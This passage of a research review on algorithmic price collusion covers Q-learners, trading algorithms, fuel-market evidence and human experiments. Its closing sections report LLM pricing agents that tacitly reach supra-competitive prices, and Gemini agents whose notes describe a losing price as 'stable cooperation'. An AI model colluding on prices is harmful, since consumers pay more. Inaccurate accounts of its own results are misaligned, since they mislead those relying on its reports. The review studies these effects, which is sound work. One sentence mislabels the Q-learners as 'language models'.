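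The gap between the current price and the normal price halves every period, so sellers can tell from the price how much of the punishment remains. Cheating sets off the same process. At a discount factor of 0.95, a seller that once produced 10 extra units would gain 200 immediately and lose about 287 in the price war that followed.

The learners reacted similarly when the researchers forced one of them to overproduce. Both then produced more than usual for several periods and gradually returned to their earlier outputs. The punishment was milder when demand was high, because weak demand alone could have produced the same price. With five demand levels, the average strategy hardly reacted to moderate price changes, and only large drops led to a price war.

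Two sellers using the invented fading rule are not in equilibrium, however, even though a brief deviation loses money. After a price of 100, both produce 95, but a seller whose rival is about to produce 95 would do best to produce about 88. A price war at the static Nash quantity avoids this problem, because 100 is the best reply to 100. The real strategies varied a lot between runs, and some may be closer to equilibrium than the average. Calzolari and colleagues report reactions to forced deviations but no best replies, so the objection that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised against the original experiment applies here too.

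The index was 0.73 with three sellers and 0.67 with four, a smaller decline than in the original price market. That may be because the sellers still had only one price to remember. Sellers paired with new partners lost about half their extra profit at first, and the index fell to about 0.40. They kept updating their Q-values without exploring, and within a few thousand periods the index had risen above 0.60.

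### Trading algorithms and two sources of high profit

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a financial market in which the profits of learning algorithms first fell and then rose again as noise increased.

Every period brings a new asset, and two speculators know its true value before they trade. Aggressive trading moves the price close to that value and leaves little profit, so both earn more if both hold back. Restraint therefore plays the role that high prices play in a product market. Noise comes from other traders, who place random orders. Many other investors ignore news about the asset's value and buy more of it when its price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders. The speculators are Q-learners that remember the last price and the last asset's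 value, which lets them judge whether the price moved more than restrained trading would explain.

Dou and colleagues compared two levels of noise in detail. A typical speculator's order in this market is a little over 100 units.

| | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of random orders | 0.1 | 100 |
| Rival's response to one aggressive trade | Trades aggressively in the next period | None |
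| Effect of more noise on the profit index | Falls | Rises |
| Effect of more patience on the profit index | Rises | Hardly any |

At low noise, the index was about 0.75, and the speculators behaved much like Green and Porter's firms. The researchers added an unexpected random order to see what would set off a punishment. An order worth 0.25 percent of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on average. Orders worth between 2.5 and 15 percent set off punishments even though no speculator had cheated. The speculators traded aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount whatever the size of the order, and reacted much more weakly in the period after.

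When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the speculators' memory, the index fell to zero. This is better evidence than the forced deviations because it shows that the high profits depended on information the speculators needed to punish. It does not show that punishment deterred every possible deviation. The team describes the outcome as approximately a Nash equilibrium, based on tests of small changes in strategy, and says it is not fully subgame perfect.

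At high noise, the speculators still held back, but only because they underestimated the profit from aggressive trading. Suppose an aggressive order earns 12 on average and a restrained one earns 10, and that noise adds or subtracts 42 from the profit on the aggressive order. With a learning rate of 0.1, and leaving future profits out of the calculation, one lucky trade raises the aggressive order's Q-value from 12 to 16.2. The speculator then keeps placing that order, and further experience brings the estimate back down. If the trade is unlucky instead, the Q-value falls to 7.8, so the speculator switches to the restrained order and rarely gets the experience that would correct the mistake. Noise affects restrained orders less because they are smaller.

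This learning bias also produced high profits at low noise when few investors ignored news. The market maker then set prices closer to the asset's expected value, and the speculators had to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they knew, which made the price a poor guide to what each had done.

Securities dealers that set prices with learning algorithms have a similar problem. In *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, Colliard describes research with Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo in which noisy feedback made it hard for algorithms to tell whether cutting prices was profitable, and the algorithms stopped exploring too soon and settled on uncompetitive prices.

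The same bias could explain some of the collusion in Calzolari and colleagues' market. A seller that produces 100 units is more exposed to a demand shock than one that produces 75, so an unlucky period lowers its Q-value more. Removing the last price from the sellers' memory, as Dou and colleagues did, would show how much of the index of 0.72 depends on punishment.

Limiting what algorithms remember is therefore an uncertain remedy. Dou and colleagues warn that it might prevent punishment but strengthen the learning bias. Their simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which at one trade a second would be between about eight months and 1,600 years.

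### Sellers that reprice at random times

In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, from August 2026, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos let sellers reprice at random moments. They used Calvano and colleagues' demand function and gave each of two Q-learners a Poisson clock, which makes an update equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. Whenever one seller's clock prompts an update, the other seller also updates with probability $q$. At $q=0$ the sellers almost never reprice together, and at $q=1$ they always do. In between, the share of a seller's updates that coincide with its rival's is

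$$\frac{2q}{1+q},$$

or two-thirds at $q=0.5$.

The researchers tested sellers with three kinds of information:

| What the seller knows when it updates | Collusion when updates rarely coincide |
|---|---|
| Nothing about past or current prices | Disappears |
| Its own last price and its rival's average price since its last update | Fragile |
| Its own last price and its rival's current price | Remains strong |

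In 100 runs for each setting, stateless sellers chose from 20 prices and explored at a constant rate. On this grid, a static Nash equilibrium can have a profit index of up to 0.043, so Conjeaud and colleagues counted anything below that as competitive. At $q=0$, profits were close to the competitive level when exploration was low. Very high exploration raised the index again, but only because the sellers chose high prices at random more often.

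Stateless sellers normally reach high prices through spontaneous coupling, in which both abandon the low price at about the same time. Suppose both sellers in the running game charge the low price and only A updates. If A tries the high price, it earns 0 until one of them updates again, while B earns 5. A learns that the high price is bad and B learns that the low price is good, so they do not return to high prices together.

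To check this explanation, Conjeaud and colleagues trained two-price sellers for 100,000 simultaneous updates and then switched to independent updates. Before the switch, the sellers moved between high and low prices, and frequent cooperation kept their Q-values high. After the switch, the Q-values fell steadily and the sellers ended up charging the low price most of the time. The published example is a single run with an exploration rate of 0.2, which the researchers chose to make the cycles easier to see. It illustrates the mechanism well but gives little evidence of how quickly coupling usually breaks down.

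### Average prices and current prices

The sellers that could see prices chose from 15 prices, with a discount factor of 0.95 and about a million updates each. When they always updated together, the rival's average price was its last price, as in the original experiment. When they updated separately, the average could understate a recent price cut. If a rival charged 1.78 for nine-tenths of the time since a seller's last update and 1.60 for the rest, the average would be 1.762. The seller would learn that its rival had probably cut its price a little, but not that the rival was now charging much less.

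With average prices and a low $q$, the researchers found hardly any retaliation, and the index was barely above its level under random pricing, which is about 0.4 in this market. This is evidence that the sellers failed to learn collusion, but an index that high still means their customers would pay more than in the static Nash equilibrium.

With current prices, the index stayed very high even at $q=0$. A seller that updates alone can respond to a price cut while it is still in force, as Klein's turn-taking sellers can.

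To detect punishment, Conjeaud and colleagues froze the sellers' strategies, forced random price cuts and recorded the next 30 updates. They compared the resulting price paths using a method that treats two paths as similar even if one unfolds more slowly. They then clustered the paths without labels to test whether trained sellers' reactions separated from those of untrained sellers. At $q=1$, the trained reactions formed a clear group. At low $q$, they still formed one for sellers that saw current prices, but not for sellers that saw averages.

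This test detects regular reactions, such as a price cut followed by a recovery. It does not measure whether the undercutter lost money or whether a longer deviation would have been profitable. The 10 runs for each value of $q$ are enough to show the large difference between current and average prices, but probably too few to locate the point at which collusion with average prices begins.

### Evidence from fuel markets

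Petrol stations offer some of the best field evidence because governments have changed when stations may reprice and what they must disclose. Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme has required stations since 2001 to change their prices once a day, all at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues cite studies that link the scheme to higher prices and tacit collusion, although the national competition authority and academic researchers have long disagreed about its effects. Germany's price-transparency system, MTS-K, publishes stations' prices but did not require them to reprice at the same time, and according to the same paper, it made the market more competitive.

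This contrast fits the simulations, in which simultaneous updates and visible prices together favoured collusion. But FuelWatch changed how often stations could reprice, whether they did so at the same time and what customers knew, so its effect on prices cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. Tam's laboratory experiment on the same kind of rule suggests that less frequent repricing alone can raise prices. FuelWatch also began 16 years before AI pricing software became widely available to German stations, so studies of its early years describe human decisions. These studies may show tacit collusion, but they cannot show that algorithms learned to punish.

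Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the software more directly. They could not see which German stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures: how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017, when the software was becoming widely available.

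Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, for example because they expect higher profits anyway. The researchers therefore used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict whether a station would adopt. The idea is that a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the authors, summarise the results in a short article with the same main title:

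- Adoption raised a station's margin by about 15 percent.
- The effect was much stronger for stations with local competitors than for local monopolies.
- In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent if all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did.

According to the team's 2020 draft, margins in two-station markets rose only if both stations adopted the software. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, monopolies should have gained from it too, and so should a station whose rival had not adopted it. The results are therefore good evidence that the software weakened competition.

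The station data are weaker evidence of learned punishment. Where all stations had adopted pricing software, a station was more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. Clark and Ershov compare this to a trigger or price-matching strategy. But matching a cut may be the most profitable reply anyway, and a programmer could have written the matching rule by hand. Stations that bought the same software might also have coordinated through its supplier. The researchers used faster reactions as one of the signs to identify adopters, so some increase in speed was to be expected, and the difference between responses to cuts and to rises is more informative.

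No one outside these companies can freeze a station's software and calculate the best reply to it, as researchers do in simulations. Punishment is at least possible, because stations can see each other's current prices. In Conjeaud and colleagues' simulations, this kind of information kept collusion strong even when updates did not coincide. Spontaneous coupling between stateless programs is a less likely explanation if stations reprice at different times.

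Since April 2026, German stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, as Tageblatt's *Hunderte Tankstellen wegen Preisverstößen bestraft* (2026) reports. Price rises now coincide, but stations can still cut prices at other times. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that in the government's first evaluation, prices had become steadier over the day, with only six to seven changes, but were probably not lower. The effect of timing will be hard to separate from other events, because prices had surged with the Iran war and a temporary tax cut was in force until the end of 2026. A cap on pump prices and station margins follows in January 2027, according to The News International's *Germany finalises fuel price cap taking effect in January 2027* (2026).

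### Three meanings of speed

A "faster" market may be one in which sellers see their rivals' actions sooner, change their own prices more often, or change them at the same time as their rivals. German pricing software probably affected the first two. FuelWatch made price changes less frequent but simultaneous.

The most direct tests of simultaneous changes come from experiments with learning agents. Conjeaud and colleagues kept the number of updates per seller about the same at every value of $q$. The average time between a rival's price change and a seller's next update also stays the same relative to the seller's usual interval, because a Poisson clock has no memory. The results for stateless sellers and sellers that see current prices therefore isolate the effect of timing. For sellers that see average prices, a lower $q$ also makes their information less accurate.

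Less research has examined how soon a seller sees its rival's action. The noise experiments changed how accurately the learners could infer an action, but the signal always arrived before the next decision. Averages are closer to a delay because some of the information in them is old. A cleaner test would be to show each seller its rival's exact price from two, five or ten periods earlier.

Calvano and colleagues came closest to testing repricing frequency when they varied the discount factor, because a longer period makes the next profit less valuable today. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the profit index from 0.85 to 0.16. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, that change corresponds to lengthening the time between price changes from about six months to ten and a half years. But those sellers saw each other's prices exactly, and when information is noisy, more frequent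 decisions can in theory make collusion impossible.

Testing that prediction with learners requires changing the discount factor and the noise together. In Calzolari and colleagues' market, halving the period would raise the discount factor from 0.95 to about 0.975 and the standard deviation of the demand shock from 10 to about 14. Calzolari and colleagues changed the noise but not the discount factor, while Dou and colleagues varied the two separately. Their results show how learners respond to noisier signals, but not whether faster repricing helps or hurts collusion when signals are noisy.

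## People and language models in the same games

A 50% cooperation rate between two Q-learners is hard to judge without knowing how others do in the same game. For decades, economists have paid volunteers to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and the results provide a comparison. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained Q-learners on games that people had already played, and recruited 240 participants for four games that lacked human data.

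### Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma

Mutual defection earned each player 25, while a lone defector earned 50 and a lone cooperator 12. The researchers varied the reward for mutual cooperation and the discount factor, which for people was the probability that the game continued for another round. The Q-learners had one-period memory and the learning settings that Calvano and colleagues analysed most closely. For each game, 1,000 pairs trained until their strategies had stayed the same for 100 million rounds or they had played a billion rounds in total. They then played with frozen policies.

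The table shows how often people cooperated, followed by the figure for Q-learners.

| Discount factor | Reward of 32 | Reward of 40 | Reward of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8%, 0% | 21%, 0% | 45%, 3% |
| 0.75 | 19%, 0% | 60%, 0.4% | 68%, 31% |
| 0.90 | 36%, 9% | 80%, 39% | 89%, 66% |
| 0.95 | 52%, 38% | 83%, 55% | 88%, 60% |

People cooperated more than the language models in all twelve games, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. Both groups cooperated more when the reward was higher and, with one exception, when the future mattered more.

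More exploration moved the Q-learners' cooperation rates closer to 0 or 100 percent. Random exploration had originally tried each action in each state about 20 times. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 1,000 times, cooperation at a discount factor of 0.95 rose to 85 percent with a reward of 40 and 91 percent with a reward of 48, slightly above the human rates. But it fell to about 8 percent with a reward of 32, where 92 percent of the learners always defected.

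Kasberger and colleagues find this surprising because they mistakenly count Pavlov as an equilibrium in that game. A player who always defects against Pavlov earns 50 and 25 in alternating rounds, or about 37.5 per round, which is more than the 32 from cooperating. Grim trigger is an equilibrium there, but learners that start by defecting rarely reach it. The extra exploration may have taught the learners that defecting against Pavlov earns more than cooperating.

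### Working out a strategy from play

Researchers can read a Q-learner's strategy from its table, but they have to infer a person's strategy from choices. The usual tool, the strategy frequency estimation method of Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, starts with a list of candidate strategies. It assumes that each player follows one of them but makes a mistake with probability $1-\sigma$ in every round. If $m$ of a player's $n$ choices match strategy $s$, the probability of those choices is

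$$P(s)=\sigma^{m}(1-\sigma)^{n-m}.$$

Suppose nine of a player's ten choices match tit-for-tat and six match always defect. At $\sigma=0.9$, the choices are 729 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under always defect. The method then finds the value of $\sigma$ and the share of players using each strategy that best explain everyone's choices.

Frozen Q-learners never deviate from their learned strategies, so a pair playing tit-for-tat would look identical to a pair that always cooperates. Kasberger and colleagues therefore forced one learner to deviate in three rounds and classified the other's responses. For learners with one-period memory, the estimated strategies closely matched those in their Q-tables.

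These are the strategies at a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 48:

| Strategy | People | Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat and its variants | 44% | 6% |
| Grim trigger and its variants | 49% | 0% |
| Pavlov | 0% | 10% |
| Lose-shift | 0% | 64% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 7% |
| Always defect | 3% | 3% |

People tended to be slower to punish than Pavlov, because many used variants in which they waited for a second or third defection, but those who used grim trigger never forgave. The exception in the cooperation rates was a fall from 66 to 60 percent between discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95. It occurred because the share of lose-shift learners rose from 56 to 64 percent, and two lose-shift learners cooperate only half the time.

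The strategies also depended on whether players changed partners. The people met a new partner in every game, while the Q-learners kept the same one throughout training. When Kasberger and colleagues had Q-learners change partners within groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10 percent except at a discount factor of 0.95 with a reward of at least 40. Lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Kasberger and colleagues caution that the groups also trained for longer. Calvano and colleagues had attributed the absence of grim trigger among their sellers to random exploration, but a permanent partner may also have contributed.

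### Prices set by people and by algorithms

The comparison had the opposite result in a simple pricing game. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, gave two or three sellers the same product to sell to 60 simulated buyers, each willing to pay up to 4. The sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, had no costs, and split the sales if they tied for the lowest price. Werner uses a static Nash price of 1 as the competitive benchmark, and the monopoly price is 4.

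People played three games, each with new opponents and a 95 percent chance of continuing after every round. In the mixed markets, they faced a Q-learner that had trained against other Q-learners and no longer updated its strategy.

| Market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
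| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

People charged more with practice. Between the first and third games, the average price rose from 2.14 to 2.84 when two people played and from 1.57 to 2.40 when three played. In the third game, three people charged about as much as three algorithms, but two people still charged much less than two algorithms.

Differences in exploration probably explain part of the conflict with the prisoner's dilemma results. In Werner's two-seller market, colluding pays each seller 120 per round, undercutting pays 180 and a price war pays 30. These payoffs give thresholds of 0.4 for grim trigger and 2/3 for Pavlov, the same as in the prisoner's dilemma with a reward of 40. In that game, Q-learners cooperated less than people when the measure of exploration was 20, but slightly more when it was 1,000. The same measure was roughly 90,000 for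 Werner's two-seller algorithms.

Werner chose an algorithm for the mixed markets by scoring each candidate on the average value it assigned to all states, and lowering the score the more often its price was not the best reply. The 100 highest-scoring algorithms in two-seller markets had all learned the same version of Pavlov. They charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise charged 1. The score favours Pavlov over grim trigger, which does badly in every state after a price war. But even before this selection, about 34 percent of algorithms across all the learning settings had learned Pavlov. In three-seller markets, Pavlov made up only 37 percent of the top 100, and most of the others had learned longer punishments.

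### People against a fixed algorithm

In this market, Pavlov deters a single rival from undercutting it, but two copies of Pavlov don't deter a person playing against both. The person can charge 3 whenever the algorithms charge 4, match their price of 1 in the next round, and repeat. Against one algorithm, this earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, or 105 on average, less than the 120 from colluding. Against two, it earns 180 and 20, or 100 on average, more than the 80 from colluding.

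Many people didn't find the more profitable plan. Werner estimates that in the last game, 61 percent of those facing one algorithm always cooperated, 29 percent exploited it and 10 percent always charged the low price. With two algorithms, 48 percent cooperated and 29 percent exploited them. When Werner replaced Pavlov with algorithms that punished for longer and could not be exploited, prices fell, perhaps because people found the more complicated strategies harder to understand.

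Prices were lowest when two people faced one algorithm. To end a price war with a Pavlov seller, both people had to charge 1 in the same round and then return to 4. Most pairs failed to coordinate this.

A more tolerant program had the opposite effect in Normann and Sternberg's *Hybrid Collusion* (2021). Each market had three or four sellers, who chose between a high and a low price. In some markets, a program set one seller's price. It chose the high price in the first round, and after that chose it with a probability equal to the share of its rivals that had done so in the previous round. Normann and Sternberg wrote this rule, so the experiment shows how people respond to a cooperative program but not what a learner would do.

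In the last of three games, excluding the opening and final rounds, sellers chose the high price this often:

| Sellers | Did people know whether a program was present? | With the program | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | No | 51% | 22% |
| Three | Yes | 38% | 28% |
| Four | Yes | 21% | 19% |

Across all three games, the program's effect was statistically significant only in the first row. Telling people whether a program was present made no significant difference. When people had to guess, they thought a program was more likely in markets that had none, perhaps because they associated low prices with machines.

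Normann and Sternberg attribute the higher prices to a lower risk in trying to collude. The program is more forgiving than grim trigger, so undercutting is slightly more tempting. But because the program reliably starts by colluding, a person has to worry about only one other seller instead of two. If each human rival is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect, grim trigger is the better choice at discount factors above 0.89 without the program and above 0.81 with it.

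The sellers using the program earned less than their rivals because it sometimes charged the high price when no other seller did. Each firm would therefore prefer a rival to adopt the program first.

### Language models set prices within a few dozen periods

A large language model has learned about pricing and strategy from its training text before it enters a market. Its weights stay fixed during play, and it adjusts by reading a record of recent play. *Who Leads and Who Collects* compared four cheap, fast models available in October 2026: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level available, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

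Each market had four sellers. The instructions told each agent to maximise its long-run profit, but did not mention coordination or reveal how demand worked. Before every decision, the agent saw the last 20 periods and two short notes that it had written to itself, one on its plan and one on what it had learned. The agents could not communicate. These are the results with four copies of the same model, averaged over the last 50 of 200 periods in 20 runs:

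| Model | Opening price | Final price | Profit index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT | 1.87 | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |

The Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Most runs that settled did so within about 30 periods. The GPT agents earned little because most of their prices drifted far above the monopoly level. Four of the Gemini runs stayed at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the static Nash profit, although the agents' notes described this as stable cooperation.

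Markets with different models could also reach high prices. Those with two Gemini and two Claude agents reached an index of 0.92, while those with one agent of each model averaged 0.02. In the mixed markets, Gemini agents tended to hold prices up but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which slightly undercut them. Normann and Sternberg's experiment also found that the seller that did most to keep prices high gained less than its rivals.

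### Instructions, notes and price wars

Lee adapted this design from experiments that Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024. They placed two GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. The agents had access to a similar history and to notes they had written themselves. According to Lee's summary, they quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to coordinate. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose.

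Fish and colleagues also analysed the agents' written plans and identified concern about price wars as one reason for the high prices. This concern resembles the logic of punishment, but a model's stated reasons may not have determined its price. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53 percent of periods and Claude agents in only 4 percent, yet Claude agents kept prices much higher when each model played against itself. The DeepSeek agents may have been describing price wars that were already under way.

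Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, repeated the 2024 design and got prices close to the joint-profit maximum. They then changed what the agents saw and how they set prices, in a market where the cheaper seller makes every sale:

- Agents that chose a price every period and saw the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high.
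- Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 or 50 periods, moved to the lowest prices.

Separate tests in the original market suggested that the information agents saw was the main cause. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high, while hiding the rival's price or summarising the history lowered them most. Each version had only five runs and results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Nearly all the agents that saw full histories and rival prices wrote about their rival in their notes. When agents saw summaries without rival prices, only 3 to 6 percent of notes mentioned the rival.

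The low-price agents could still be attractive to a firm. Against four standard learning algorithms, they earned 71 to 72 percent of the total profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. Agents with full histories did worse against learners that could calculate what every price would have earned. One such learner stayed just below the language model's high price and earned 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped holding its high price, and both prices fell.

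### What carries over from Q-learners

Patience and the reward for cooperation affect people and Q-learners in similar ways. Language models have so far responded less to both. Kasberger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's cooperation did not respond to the discount factor or the reward. The literature review in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes a similar result, in which models cooperated often whatever the incentives. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models over 100 rounds. When opponents changed, people cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time.

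These models are small or old, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between providers and model generations. For example, the GPT5-mini agents in Luo and colleagues' meta-game mostly behaved like grim trigger instead of cooperating unconditionally.

Two major objections to the Q-learning results apply less to language models. First, Q-learners need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, while most of the language-model runs that settled took only a few dozen. Second, frozen Q-learners lose most of their extra profit when they face a new partner. The Gemini and Claude agents had never trained together in this market, but they kept prices near the monopoly level. People in Werner's experiment also raised their prices from game to game, even though they always met new opponents.

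Hiding information can have opposite effects on Q-learners and language models. In Calzolari and colleagues' market with constant demand, Q-learners earned more when they could see only the market price. Bichler and colleagues' language-model agents charged less when they could not see the rival's price. A rule that limits the data available to pricing software might therefore lead language models to charge less but help Q-learners coordinate.

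It is unclear whether language models deter undercutting any better than Q-learners do. In Lee's market, a seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would earn about 70 percent more if its three rivals did not respond. Gemini and Claude agents lowered their prices after about half of new undercuts in the first 30 periods, but after only about a fifth of later ones. If three rivals responded independently at that later rate, about half of undercuts would bring no immediate response. But many of the recorded undercuts may have been only a few cents, and a larger cut might have provoked more retaliation. Because a model's weights do not change during the game, researchers could test this by replaying the same history with price cuts of different sizes and lengths.
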